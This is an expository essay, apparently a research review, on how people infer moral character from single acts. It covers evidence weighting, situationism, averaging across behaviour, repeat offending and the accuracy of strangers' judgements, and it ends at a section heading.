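If a colleague returns a lost wallet on Monday and steals one on Friday, most people would conclude that he is dishonest. In 1979 the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer explained that people expect an honest person to rarely do anything very dishonest, but expect a dishonest person to behave honestly much of the time, because honesty often benefits him or because somebody is watching. A theft is therefore strong evidence against an honest character, while either kind of person might return a wallet.

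People judging ability give more weight to good performances than to bad ones, the reverse of how they judge morality. A strong chess player can blunder, but a beginner cannot play a brilliant game, so one brilliant game is stronger evidence of skill than one blunder is of its absence. John Skowronski and Donal Carlston (1987) argued that both patterns arise because observers give more weight to acts that better distinguish one kind of person from another. They asked people how likely honest, dishonest, intelligent and stupid people were to act out of character, and the answers largely fitted the pattern that Reeder and Brewer had described.

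As an invented example of how large the effect could be, suppose that honest people take 2 per cent of their chances to cheat and dishonest people take 30 per cent.

| What the person does | Honest people | Dishonest people | Likelihood ratio | From even odds, the observer becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 2% | 30% | 15 for dishonesty | 94% sure the person is dishonest |
| Does not cheat | 98% | 70% | 1.4 for honesty | 58% sure the person is honest |

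It would take about eight honest acts to cancel out one act of cheating, even if all the acts were independent, so an observer would be wrong to give the two kinds of act equal weight.

These numbers assume that honest people hardly ever cheat, but people may not expect this of someone who is only moderately honest. Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues (2017), in *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, asked 48 Italian students how likely an honest person was to behave dishonestly and a dishonest person to behave honestly, and the same for 14 other pairs of moral traits. On average, the students thought the good person was 5.6 percentage points more likely to act out of character than the bad person. Later studies found the same pattern for specific acts, such as telling the truth or omitting some information, and among Americans as well as Italians.

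If observers apply Bayes' rule to these expectations, and both probabilities are below half, an ordinary good act is slightly stronger evidence of character than an ordinary bad one. Rusconi and colleagues suspect that the expectations are partly self-protective, since it is safer to be ready for a decent person's lapses than to count on a dishonest person's honesty. A second group of students also estimated how common each virtue was. On average they thought fewer than half of people had it, so they would have been somewhat suspicious of a stranger before seeing the stranger do anything.

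Two other studies cast doubt on a general rule that bad acts are more informative than good ones. In *Impression formation stimuli* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2022), 400 people in the United States rated 160 acts on several qualities, including how valuable each act was for forming an impression, on a scale from 0 to 8. Shaking a crying baby so hard that it suffered brain damage scored 7.2, turning one's home into a shelter for flood victims 7.0, and sneezing loudly in an important meeting 1.6. Very good and very bad acts both scored highly, and bad acts had no reliable advantage. But people found acts less believable the more telling they seemed, so an observer who hears a very revealing story about somebody has reason to check first whether it happened.

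Adams, Ybarra and Schwabe (2026), in *Separate and unequal*, ran three studies with 60, 104 and 142 participants, who read single sentences about 14 men, such as one who had helped a relative and another who had failed to. In all three studies, participants explained the good acts by the men's characters more than they did the bad acts, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. They also drew stronger conclusions about character, good and bad, from acts to do with equality and property than from acts to do with family, bravery, loyalty to a community, returning favours or obeying superiors. In the third study, memorising an eight-digit number made no reliable difference to these conclusions.

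The wording may explain some of this. Every bad act was a failure to do something, and people may readily assume that a man who failed to help had a good reason. The sentence for equality described a man who "showed equal kindness and compassion to all others", which is more a way of life than a single act, so readers would naturally infer a good character from it. That explanation does not cover the sentence for property, which said only that a man respected somebody else's property.

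The results are easier to reconcile if what an act reveals about a trait depends on how often people without that trait would do the same thing. Many dishonest people would return a wallet while somebody was watching, so returning one then shows little about honesty. Few selfish people would donate a kidney to a colleague, an act that scored 6.9 in Mickelberg and colleagues' ratings. Observers often learn more from bad acts because decent people have strong reasons to avoid them, while almost anyone may find some reason to do a good deed that takes little effort. This difference shrinks or disappears when the good deed requires a great sacrifice or the bad act is the kind of lapse that everybody has.

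### When a selfish motive taints a kind act

A good deed seems less good when people learn that the person gained from it. In *Tainted Altruism* (2014), George Newman and Daylian Cain described a man who volunteered where a woman worked because he wanted to win her affection. Some readers read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others that she worked at a coffee shop. Readers judged him more harshly when he volunteered at the shelter, although his motive was the same in both cases and only the shelter helped the homeless.

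Newman and Cain explain this by the comparisons readers make. The man at the shelter makes them think of someone who helps homeless people out of concern for them, and he seems worse by comparison. The man at the coffee shop does not make them think of charity. Some readers may also have thought the man at the shelter was pretending to care about the homeless, and a willingness to deceive would be a real difference in character.

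Knowing the man's motive helps an observer predict what he will do. If the woman leaves the shelter, he will probably leave too. But the man at the coffee shop would probably also leave if the woman did, so prediction does not explain why readers prefer him. Readers were also told why the man at the shelter had volunteered, so the experiment shows how they judged him once they knew his motive. The shelter's manager would see only a new volunteer and have to guess why he came.

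Observers can also think less of a good deed because of who did it, even when they see nothing selfish in the motive. Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *Moral contamination*, told participants about a man called Leonard who ran into a burning building, "without thinking and completely on impulse", to save a child's kitten. Some also learned that he had raped and assaulted seven women. In one experiment, 314 people rated the moral goodness of the rescue from 1 to 7. It scored 5.92 when they knew nothing else about Leonard and 5.37 when they knew about the assaults.

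Protzko and Schooler also asked participants whether Leonard had another motive. About 3 per cent of those who knew nothing about him suspected one, compared with about 16 per cent of those who knew that he was a rapist. When the researchers excluded everyone who suspected a hidden motive, people who knew of the assaults still rated the rescue lower. So someone who belittles a good deed by a person they despise may not have inferred a bad motive. By contrast, participants judged bad acts about equally harshly whoever committed them.

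### Disgust and broken laws

In the experiments with the cat and the slur, the act that did less harm seemed to show worse character. Some psychologists think that people feel anger at harm and disgust at bad character. The cat story gave only weak support for this when another team used it. People reported slightly more disgust at the man who beat the cat and slightly more anger at the man who beat his girlfriend, but Giner-Sorolla and Chapman's (2017) *Corrigendum* to their paper describes both differences only as trends, and either could be due to chance. *Moral Disgust Is Elicited By Bad Moral Character, Not Merely Impurity Violations* (Schaeffer and Wiggins, 2019) reports two attempts to repeat a different experiment from Giner-Sorolla and Chapman's paper, and both supported the idea.

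*Dark personality traits spark moral disgust even when nobody gets hurt* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments that Daqing Liu and Giner-Sorolla published that year. In the first, 191 British adults read about people who had, for example, sworn in public or filed a false insurance claim. When a bystander criticised them, these people reacted in one of four ways: they showed pleasure at other people's distress, denied having done harm, expressed regret or did not react. The offences were the same in each case, so any difference in how participants felt came from the reaction. After allowing for anger, disgust averaged 4.20 out of 7 towards people who showed pleasure, 3.67 towards those who denied harm, 3.53 towards those who did not react and 3.11 towards those who expressed regret. After allowing for disgust, anger hardly varied. Participants also judged the people who showed pleasure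 to have much worse characters.

The results fit the theory that people judge someone's character to be bad and then feel disgusted, but the experiment cannot show that the judgement came first. If the disgust sometimes comes first, observers may mistake it for evidence about the other person's character. The offender's reactions seem relevant to motive, since someone who enjoys other people's distress may have acted partly to cause it. But real offenders can also smile because they are embarrassed or frightened, and observers can mistake this for enjoyment.

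Whether an act is legal can change how people judge it, even if the person's motive is the same. In *Between Law and Conscience*, a report of three experiments with 1,226 participants, people judged acts to be more wrong when they were described as "illegal" than as "not illegal". Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral*, an account by one of the researchers, says that they also judged the person to be less moral. Illegal acts seemed more wrong even when people broke the law by accident or an unelected government had made the law.

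It is partly reasonable to infer a person's motives from the fact that their act was illegal. Someone who knowingly breaks the law is willing to break it, and a ban may be a sign that an act does more harm than it appears to. But a person who does not know about a law cannot have meant to break it, so the ban is no evidence of what they wanted. An observer who hears that a neighbour did something illegal should ask whether the neighbour knew it was illegal.

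### Do these judgements predict what people will do?

Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier argue that judgements of this kind are useful because people need to know whom they can trust, and can often learn more about that from a revealing act than from a harmful one. They see many apparent errors of moral judgement as sensible ways of finding out about character. For example, if a company chairman cares only about profit and his product damages the environment as a side effect, observers say he harmed it intentionally. If the side effect is good, they do not say he helped the environment intentionally. Uhlmann and colleagues cite evidence that observers are responding to the values he seems to have.

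This defence works only if the acts that people find revealing predict what the person does later. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite two studies to show that cruelty to animals predicts later behaviour. A 2004 study examined how children who set fires or were cruel to animals turned out as adolescents. A 2005 study of which men abuse their partners found that abuse of pets was one of the warning signs.

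Both studies give an observer reason to worry about a man who beats a cat. But they compare people who are cruel to animals with people who are not, whereas participants compared a man who had beaten a cat with a man who had beaten a woman. The second man has already been violent to a partner, which cruelty to animals is supposed to predict. Neither study implies that he is less dangerous or less cruel than the first man. A single outburst by an adult is also weaker evidence than a childhood habit of hurting animals.

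John, Robert, Leonard and the factory managers are fictional, so they have no later behaviour to compare with people's judgements of them. In the experiments where people played games for money, those who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma had earlier been more generous to a stranger, so one choice was some evidence about another. Studies that follow the same people across many acts could test whether this holds between very different situations, such as a man's treatment of a cat and his honesty at work.

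The ratings need careful interpretation even as measurements of what observers think. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026) examines experiments in which different groups of people judge different acts. People who see only a prank may rate it at the top of the scale because they have nothing worse to compare it with. Changing the method of measurement led to a conclusion almost opposite to that of a recent study of whether people blame others for bad luck. The second cat experiment compared ratings from separate groups, but participants had first judged three other offences, including a hit-and-run by a drunk driver, which gave them a common standard. In the first experiment, and in the one with the slur, everybody compared the two men directly.

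An inference can also be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. A parent who hears that a babysitter once shook a child should find another babysitter, even if the chance that he would do it again is only one in ten. Replacing a safe babysitter is a small inconvenience compared with the risk that a dangerous one could kill the child. But a one-in-ten chance doesn't justify telling the neighbours that he is violent. Similarly, an applicant who suspects that a landlord dislikes foreigners can sensibly look for another flat on evidence much too weak to justify accusing him.

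## Studies that follow the same people across many acts

To find out how well one act represents a person, researchers have to watch the same people repeatedly and check whether those who behave worse than others on one occasion also do so on another. Psychologists have done this since the 1920s, and for many years they argued bitterly about what the results meant.

### Children who cheated on one test and not on the next

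In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody would find out. In one test, the researchers secretly copied the children's papers before the children marked their own answers, so they could see who had changed any. Other tests involved work done at home, athletic contests in which children reported their own scores, and party games in which they could peep. Hartshorne and May reported in *Studies in Deceit* (1928) that a child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely than other children to cheat in another.

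The correlation between any two tests was typically between 0.2 and 0.3. A correlation of 1 would mean that a child's honesty on one test exactly predicted their honesty on the other, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it didn't help predict it. If honesty follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 means that a child who was more honest than average on one test had a 56 per cent chance of being more honest than average on the other. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was a collection of habits tied to particular situations, and that it made little sense to call a child honest or dishonest in general.

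Forty years later, Walter Mischel reviewed these results and several similar ones in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He was interested in *cross-situational consistency*, the degree to which people keep their rank on a trait from one kind of situation to another. According to Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), Mischel consistently found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. The most talkative person at a party, for example, is unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. Many psychologists concluded that traits do not exist and that studying personality was pointless.

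### Averaging over many acts

In 1979 Seymour Epstein replied that Mischel's critics and supporters had both been looking at single acts. One exam question is a poor measure of how much a student knows, because the student may have happened to revise that topic or may have misread the question. A long exam works better because these accidents tend to cancel out. Epstein showed that behaviour and feelings likewise become much more predictable when researchers average them over many days.

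A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 gives the size of the improvement. Treat each act as the sum of two parts, one reflecting the person's usual level and the other reflecting the particular occasion. If two single acts correlate at r, the usual level accounts for a share r of the variance in people's acts, and the occasion accounts for the remaining 1 − r. Averaging n acts leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by n. The average therefore has a reliability, meaning a correlation with another average of n acts by the same people, of

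r / (r + (1 − r)/n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If two single acts correlate at 0.2, the average of 10 acts has a reliability of 0.71 (2/2.8), and the average of 40 acts has a reliability of 0.91 (8/8.8).

| Acts in each average | Correlation between two such averages | Chance that someone above the norm in the first is above it in the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 75% |
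| 40 | 0.91 | 86% |

The formula also implies that the correlation between a single act and the person's average over an unlimited number of acts is the square root of r, which is 0.45 if r is 0.2. At that correlation, someone who behaves worse than average on one occasion has about a 65 per cent chance of being worse than average in the long run. One act therefore predicts a person's usual conduct better than it predicts their next act, but it predicts neither well.

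The same figure also limits how well a child's average honesty can predict a single act. Even an observer who knew that average exactly could predict the child's conduct on one test with a correlation of only 0.45. We should therefore expect low correlations with single acts, such as those Mischel found, even if people do differ in lasting ways.

Hartshorne and May also tested how willing children were to help others, and any two of these tests correlated at only about 0.2. But a total score from five of the tests correlated at 0.61 with the children's reputation for helpfulness among their teachers and classmates, as J. Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley pointed out in 1983.

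As with the dinner guest's remarks, averaging helps only if the occasions vary. In 1982 Mischel and Philip Peake reported on 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota. They had measured the students' conscientiousness in 19 ways, such as whether they came to class, handed in work on time and kept their rooms tidy. Even after averaging each kind of behaviour over repeated occasions, they found that one kind correlated with another at only about 0.13. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a total over all 19 kinds would still have a reliability of 0.74. That total would show which students were more conscientious overall, but would help little in predicting whether a student with a tidy room would hand in an essay on time.

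Feelings seem to be more consistent across situations than conscientious behaviour was. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, gave 42 students at the University of Illinois alarm watches that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. The students recorded how they felt and what they were doing each time, producing 3,512 reports. Single reports were rarely very consistent, but the students' average levels of pleasant and unpleasant feeling over three weeks correlated at about 0.8 with their averages over another three. Averages also tended to be consistent between work and recreation, company and solitude, and familiar and novel situations. Diener and Larsen had expected feelings to be more consistent than behaviour, because each situation rewards and punishes different behaviour.

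### A wide range around a steady average

Fleeson's own studies use a similar method. Participants carry a small electronic device for a few weeks and rate several times a day, on a scale from 1 to 7, how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and intellectual their current behaviour is. Each participant gets a *density distribution* for each trait, which shows how often they acted at each level.

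Most people act in quite introverted and quite extraverted ways within the same few weeks. A typical person's behaviour varies more from moment to moment than people's averages differ from one another, and about as much as the person's mood does. But each person's average hardly changes. When Fleeson compared people's averages in one week with their averages in another, the correlation was typically around 0.9. He concludes that both sides of the debate were right, because traits predict single acts poorly and long-run averages very well.

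These two findings are mathematically consistent. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, cite earlier estimates that differences between people account for 18 to 33 per cent of the variance in momentary behaviour. That share is also the expected correlation between two randomly chosen moments from the same people's lives. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 40 moments would therefore have a reliability of 0.90 at the lower estimate and 0.95 at the higher one.

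People's averages may be stable only because their weeks are alike, and participants in these studies rate themselves. A teacher who talks to classes every week would seem more extraverted than a night watchman who works alone, whatever their personalities. *Trait enactments as density distributions* (Fleeson and Law, 2015) addressed both problems by having 183 observers rate the behaviour of 97 people, who each came to a laboratory for 20 one-hour sessions. The researchers controlled the situations, and people's averages still correlated at about 0.8. The observers' ratings also confirmed that most of the variation was within each person. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports similar results, with week-to-week correlations of at least 0.93 for how neurotic, extraverted and open people's experiences were.

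In *Eavesdropping on Character*, Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015) studied everyday moral behaviour rather than traits such as extraversion. They asked 186 people to wear a recorder that switched on for 30 or 50 seconds every 9 to 18 minutes over one or two weekends. The participants knew that researchers would code their daily behaviour, but not that the researchers were interested in morality. Three coders listened to each recording in which the participant spoke and noted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as thanking, apologising, offering help, criticising and blaming. The researchers then tested whether people who behaved better than others at one time also did so at another.

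The study found stable differences between people in their moral behaviour. For comparison, it also measured how consistently people used words with no moral content, such as articles and prepositions. Moral behaviour was about as stable, which is a demanding standard because people rarely change their use of "the" to make a good impression. But the recorder could capture only audible and fairly common behaviour, so the study provides no direct evidence about theft, violence or heroism. Some of the 14 kinds of behaviour, such as sarcasm and pessimism, are also doubtful measures of morality.

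### If this situation, then that behaviour

People with the same average can differ in ways that matter to an observer. Suppose two managers each shout at someone about once a week, one when his superiors criticise him and the other when junior staff make mistakes. They would have the same average score for aggression, but their colleagues would describe them differently and probably suspect different motives.

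Mischel came to think such patterns were the consistency psychologists had been missing. With Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright, he studied children at a residential summer camp, where staff recorded each child's behaviour over six weeks. The researchers compared how children reacted to the same few events, such as teasing by another child or a warning from an adult. Some became verbally aggressive mainly when an adult warned them, and others mainly when another child approached them. When they split the observations in half, many children showed a similar pattern in both halves. In 1994 the researchers described these patterns as stable "if this situation, then that behaviour" profiles.

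In 1995 Mischel and Shoda proposed a theory, the *cognitive-affective personality system*, to explain why the same person behaves differently in different situations. On this theory, a person has a lasting network of beliefs, feelings, expectations and goals, and each situation activates only some parts of it. Someone with a lasting expectation of rejection may be charming to strangers and hostile to a partner who comes home late, because only the partner's lateness looks like rejection.

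A pattern of this kind can narrow down the possible motives much more than an average can. The manager who shouts after criticism may be afraid of losing his job, which would explain why he is patient on quieter days. But the observer has to identify which part of the situation prompts the behaviour, and people respond to a situation as they see it. Bauditz and colleagues give the example of two commuters in the same traffic jam, one of whom feels trapped while the other enjoys the music. They studied 189 people who took part in standardised online discussions and another 1,596 in daily life. In daily life, the links between how people saw a situation and how they behaved depended on where they were, whom they were with and what they were doing, and some links reversed direction. Learning a person's patterns therefore takes many observations in several settings, which a stranger rarely has.

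### Do most people lack virtues and vices?

From 1998 the philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman used the psychologists' findings to attack the idea of character. In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character* (2002), Doris describes the global traits he disputes. A person with a global trait shows it reliably both when similar situations recur and across very different ones, including some that discourage it. A compassionate person, for example, would help friends and strangers, on good days and bad ones. Doris accepts that people have *local* traits, which are tied to narrow situations.

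The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) reconstructs the argument as follows. If most people had broad virtues and vices, careful experiments would show most people behaving accordingly. Experiments do not show this, so most people probably lack such traits. Harman and Doris concentrated on compassion because psychologists had often studied helping, and they drew on experiments such as these.

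- Alice Isen and Paula Levin (1972) left a dime in the coin slot of a public telephone for some callers and not for others. Afterwards a woman dropped some papers nearby. Of those who had found a dime, 88 per cent helped to pick them up, compared with 4 per cent of the others.
- Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin (1969) let participants hear a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 per cent tried to help. Of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing, 7 per cent did.
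- John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent theology students across a campus to give a talk, past a man slumped in a doorway. About 63 per cent of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who thought they were late.
- In one version of Milgram's experiments with electric shocks, 80 per cent of participants continued to at least 270 volts, when the victim was screaming and demanding to be let out, and 65 per cent went on to the maximum of 450.

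Harman and Doris were struck by how little it took to change people's conduct, since a compassionate person's help should not depend on finding a dime. Milgram's participants were just as sensitive to their situation. When two experimenters gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, participants stopped giving shocks at that point or one step later.

Isen and Levin tested only 41 people, and later researchers had trouble repeating their result, although many other experiments have found that people in a good mood help more. Philip Zimbardo's prison experiment, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, also featured in the debate. Researchers now give it much less weight, partly because records show that the experimenters coached the guards.

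Laboratory studies of emergencies may also be misleading. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) examined 219 security-camera recordings of public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of them. On average, though, only 3.76 of the 16.29 bystanders present intervened, or fewer than one in four.

Even if every result held up, these experiments would be limited because they observed each person only once. In *Do Broad Character Traits Exist?* (2016), William Fleeson and Michael Furr argue that only repeated assessments of the same people can show whether character traits exist. A hard exam lowers everybody's marks, but the best student may still come top. Similarly, hurrying could make every theology student less helpful without changing which of them were the most helpful. To find out, Darley and Batson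 would have had to watch the same students on other days.

Fleeson and Furr's objection shows that the experiments cannot rule out consistent differences in compassion between people. But if 65 per cent of people will go to 450 volts, then at most 35 per cent have compassion strong enough to withstand that much pressure, and one observation of each person is enough to show this. Many defenders of Aristotle accept this conclusion. Their most common reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that virtue was always supposed to be rare.

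Doris cites Aristotle's claim that a good person will never do hateful and mean acts, and no average can guarantee that. Doris had also objected that averages do not help an observer predict what somebody will do on a particular occasion. Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2017), in *Challenging Doris’ Attack on Aggregation*, reply that averaging makes virtuous behaviour highly predictable and shows that people do differ in broad virtues. Both sides are right, because the reply concerns average behaviour and Doris's objection concerns single occasions. An employer choosing a cashier who will handle money every day for years should care about the average, but someone deciding whether to leave a bag with a stranger for five minutes needs to predict a single act.

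Few psychologists now deny that people differ morally in lasting ways. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, treat these differences as established and say that differences in values, virtues and behaviour predict how people fare socially and at work. But they doubt that anyone could measure how good a person is overall, partly because nobody knows how to weigh honesty against kindness.

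Doris accepts the rule that an act shows little about a person if most people in the same situation would have done it. By this rule, obeying Milgram's experimenter was weak evidence of cruelty, and refusing was much stronger evidence of compassion.

### Does one grave act predict another?

A serious wrong is usually something most people don't do, so an observer might learn more from it than from an ordinary lapse. The best way to check is to follow people over time, as researchers have done with infidelity.

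For *Once a Cheater, Always a Cheater?* (2017), Knopp, Scott and colleagues surveyed Americans in serious relationships every four to six months for five years, and analysed the 484 who moved from one relationship to another in that time. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Cheating Then and Again*, one of the researchers reports that 45 per cent of those who said they had been unfaithful in the first relationship said they were unfaithful in the second, compared with 18 per cent of the rest. After adjustment for age, gender, race and social class, those who had been unfaithful in the first relationship had roughly three times the odds of infidelity in the next, which corresponds to about two and a half times the probability.

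Infidelity in one relationship is evidence about the next, yet more than half of those who had been unfaithful were not unfaithful again. The article reports that 44 per cent of the sample were unfaithful in at least one of the two relationships. This implies that about 32 per cent were unfaithful in the first, and that nearly half of those who were unfaithful in the second had been faithful in the first. The correlation between the two is about 0.28, similar to the correlations between Hartshorne and May's tests of cheating. Each "act" here is a whole relationship, lasting about three years on average, so it already covers many opportunities to be unfaithful.

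The sample is limited to people whose first relationship had ended, most of them unmarried, and the study relies on their own reports. People willing to admit one affair to a researcher may also be more willing to admit another, which would make infidelity look more consistent than it is.

Knopp and colleagues also asked people about their partners. Those who knew that their first partner had been unfaithful had about twice the odds of reporting infidelity by the next, while those who only suspected their first partner had about four times the odds of suspecting the next. Some people may keep choosing unfaithful partners, but the stronger carryover of suspicion suggests that some of the consistency comes from the person who suspects.

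Criminal records let researchers follow much larger groups. In *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (1972), Marvin Wolfgang, Robert Figlio and Thorsten Sellin traced 9,945 boys born in 1945 who grew up in Philadelphia. About 35 per cent had a recorded offence by the age of 18, though many of the offences were minor. The share who went on to another offence rose from 54 per cent after the first to 65 per cent after the second and 72 per cent after the third.

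One offence was therefore a fairly poor guide to whether a boy would offend again, but another became more likely with each further offence. We would expect this if the records gradually separated boys with a lasting tendency to offend from those who had offended once. But a first offence could also lead to later ones without revealing anything about a boy's character, because he can lose his job and his law-abiding friends after a conviction, and the police may keep a closer watch on boys they already know.

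For more serious crimes, the risk that an offender will repeat the crime can be low even when it is much higher than other people's risk of committing it. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics followed prisoners released in 30 states in 2005 for nine years. Police arrested 7.7 per cent of those who had served time for rape or sexual assault for another such offence, compared with 2.3 per cent of the other prisoners. Many sexual offences never lead to an arrest, so the true rates of offending must be higher. Predicting such an arrest for everyone in the first group would have been wrong more than nine times out of ten, even though their risk was more than three times that of the other prisoners.

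### Consistent conduct and consistent motives

Nearly all of these studies measure what people do or how they feel, and they seldom record why people act. A person's motives can be much more or much less consistent than their behaviour.

Suppose a boy wants above all for his father to admire him. He cheats on a test he takes at home because his father praises high marks. He refuses to cheat in a race because his father is watching, and gives away his pocket money when his father has been talking about generosity. Hartshorne and May would have found him inconsistent in both honesty and generosity, but he wants the same thing each time. Rachana Kamtekar, one of Doris's critics, similarly argues in her work on virtue that a person can seem very inconsistent to other people while acting consistently with their own values, goals and plans.

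People can also behave consistently for changing reasons. A cashier may never take money from the till, sometimes because she thinks stealing is wrong, sometimes because there is a camera above it, and sometimes because she doesn't need the money. Doris thinks that having a virtue involves having the right values, and that an honest person who is asked to justify what they did should mention some of them. He also quotes Nick Carraway, the narrator of *The Great Gatsby*, who says that after a certain point he doesn't care what conduct is founded on. An employer might agree while the camera works, but if it breaks, the cashier's reasons could affect whether she steals.

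What the famous experiments show also depends on the participants' motives. In 2005 the psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver argued that many of the people who sat still while a woman cried out in the next room were confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves by overreacting. They think people underestimate how powerful this fear is. If Sabini and Silver are right, an observer who saw exactly what these people did and concluded that they did not care about the woman would have been wrong about their motive. Other critics of Doris suggest that Milgram's participants felt compassion but that obedience outweighed it.

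Bollich and colleagues' coders found it much harder to agree about an attitude than about an act when they judged the study's recordings. The reliability of the three coders' combined judgements, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.98 for apologies and 0.95 for expressions of affection, but 0.49 for blaming, 0.39 for sarcasm, and 0.38 for being condescending or arrogant. Some of the low-scoring behaviours were very rare, which makes reliability harder to achieve. But coders can usually recognise an apology from the words, whereas to identify condescension they have to judge what the speaker thinks of the other person.

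Even acts that look the same may not be comparable. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that keeping a windfall of $100 means something different if the money would help pay for a child's dental treatment. If someone keeps the money this year and gives it away next year, when the dentist's bill is paid, a researcher who counted only donations would record a change, though the person may have been equally generous both times.

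The evidence on feelings comes closest to showing how long motives last. The students Diener and Larsen studied differed in how unhappy, frustrated, worried and angry they generally were, and these differences persisted, although a single report seldom revealed them. Hostility may persist too, but the students reported general moods with no particular target. To learn whether a landlord who refused one foreign applicant out of hostility would feel hostile towards the next, researchers would have to ask landlords for their reasons each time and then decide whether to believe them.

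## Tests of how accurately strangers judge people

To test how accurately observers judge strangers, researchers need to know the truth about those strangers. Motives are hard to establish, so most researchers ask observers about something easier to check, such as how sociable a stranger is or whether a statement is a lie.

### Judgements from a few minutes of behaviour

A *thin slice* is a short excerpt from someone's behaviour, usually less than five minutes of video or sound. Ambady and Rosenthal (1992) coined the term in *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*, which combined the results of 44 studies that used such excerpts. They included only studies that checked judgments against something other than people's own accounts of themselves, such as a supervisor's rating of a therapist, students' ratings of a teacher, whether a patient had depression,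 or whether the person on the tape was lying because an experimenter had told them to.

On average, the judges' ratings correlated with the criterion at 0.39. The correlation was 0.47 for outcomes in social psychology, 0.41 for clinical outcomes and 0.31 for lies, though these differences could be due to chance. Ambady and Rosenthal describe 0.39 as equivalent to classifying people correctly nearly 70 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent without the excerpt. This comparison overstates the excerpts' usefulness, because someone who had seen nothing could still guess right half the time. If ratings and outcomes both follow a bell curve, a person the judges rated above average has a 63 per cent chance of being above average on the criterion.

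A single judge does worse than a group. The median study had 37 judges, and researchers usually compared the criterion with the judges' pooled opinion, in which personal quirks tend to cancel out. If any two judges' ratings correlate at 0.3, which is typical of strangers, and the pooled opinion of 37 judges correlates with the criterion at 0.39, each judge alone would reach about 0.22. The lower figure applies when one landlord judges an applicant.

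The best-known result comes from a later study, Ambady and Rosenthal's *Half a Minute* (1993), which compared strangers' ratings of 13 university teachers with students' ratings at the end of the semester. The strangers saw less than 30 seconds of silent video of each teacher. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84 for how optimistic the teachers seemed, 0.82 for how confident and 0.76 for an overall score, according to Lumen Learning's *Initial Impression Formation*. These correlations are very high, but they show agreement with the students' opinions, and both groups may have responded to a lively manner, whatever the students learned. The correlation for honesty was only 0.32, which could be chance with so few teachers. Nobody measured how honest the teachers were, so we can't tell whether the strangers misjudged their honesty.

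In the 1992 analysis, clips of under 30 seconds predicted outcomes as well as clips of five minutes. Murphy and Hall (2021), in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, point out that this result came from comparing different studies, which also differed in whom the judges watched and what they judged. When researchers cut the same recordings to different lengths, one-minute excerpts predicted other facts about the people somewhat less well than the full five minutes did, and two-minute excerpts did nearly as well as the full recordings. In every such comparison Murphy and Hall know of, the participants were mostly White Europeans or Americans. The research therefore provides little evidence about how well a landlord and an applicant from different parts of the world would judge each other.

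### Which traits strangers get right

Personality psychologists usually measure five broad traits, the Big Five. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, combined 263 samples covering more than 44,000 people who had been rated on these traits by someone else. One analysis used people's self-ratings as the standard for accuracy. The table gives the average correlation between a person's self-rating and one other person's rating of them.

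| Trait | Stranger | Work colleague | Friend | Family member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion (outgoing, energetic) | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness (organised, reliable) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Openness (curious, imaginative) | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Agreeableness (kind, cooperative) | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Emotional stability (calm, seldom anxious) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

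At these correlations, a stranger who thinks somebody is more outgoing than average has a 57 per cent chance of being right, and one who thinks somebody is kinder than average has a 53 per cent chance. Agreeableness is probably the closest of the five traits to what the applicant wants to know about the landlord.

Strangers agree with one another much more than they agree with the person they are judging. Two strangers' ratings of the same person's agreeableness correlate at about 0.27, three times the figure in the table. If the applicant takes a friend to the viewing and the friend also gets a bad feeling about the landlord, the applicant will feel surer, but both may just have reacted to the same frown.

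The figures are low partly because people can be vain or mistaken when they rate themselves. Connelly and Ones found that other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did. But that result is for raters in general, many of whom knew the person well.

A stranger can also describe someone fairly well without having noticed anything about them. Most people are more friendly than hostile and more honest than dishonest, so an observer who says this of everybody will usually be right. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* measures this kind of accuracy separately from accuracy about how a person differs from the average. First impressions closely followed the average person's profile, with a slope of 0.82, where zero would mean no relation. The slope for a person's distinctive traits was 0.09. In Bayesian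 terms, the observers relied mostly on base rates and very little on evidence about the individual.

### Four steps to an accurate judgement

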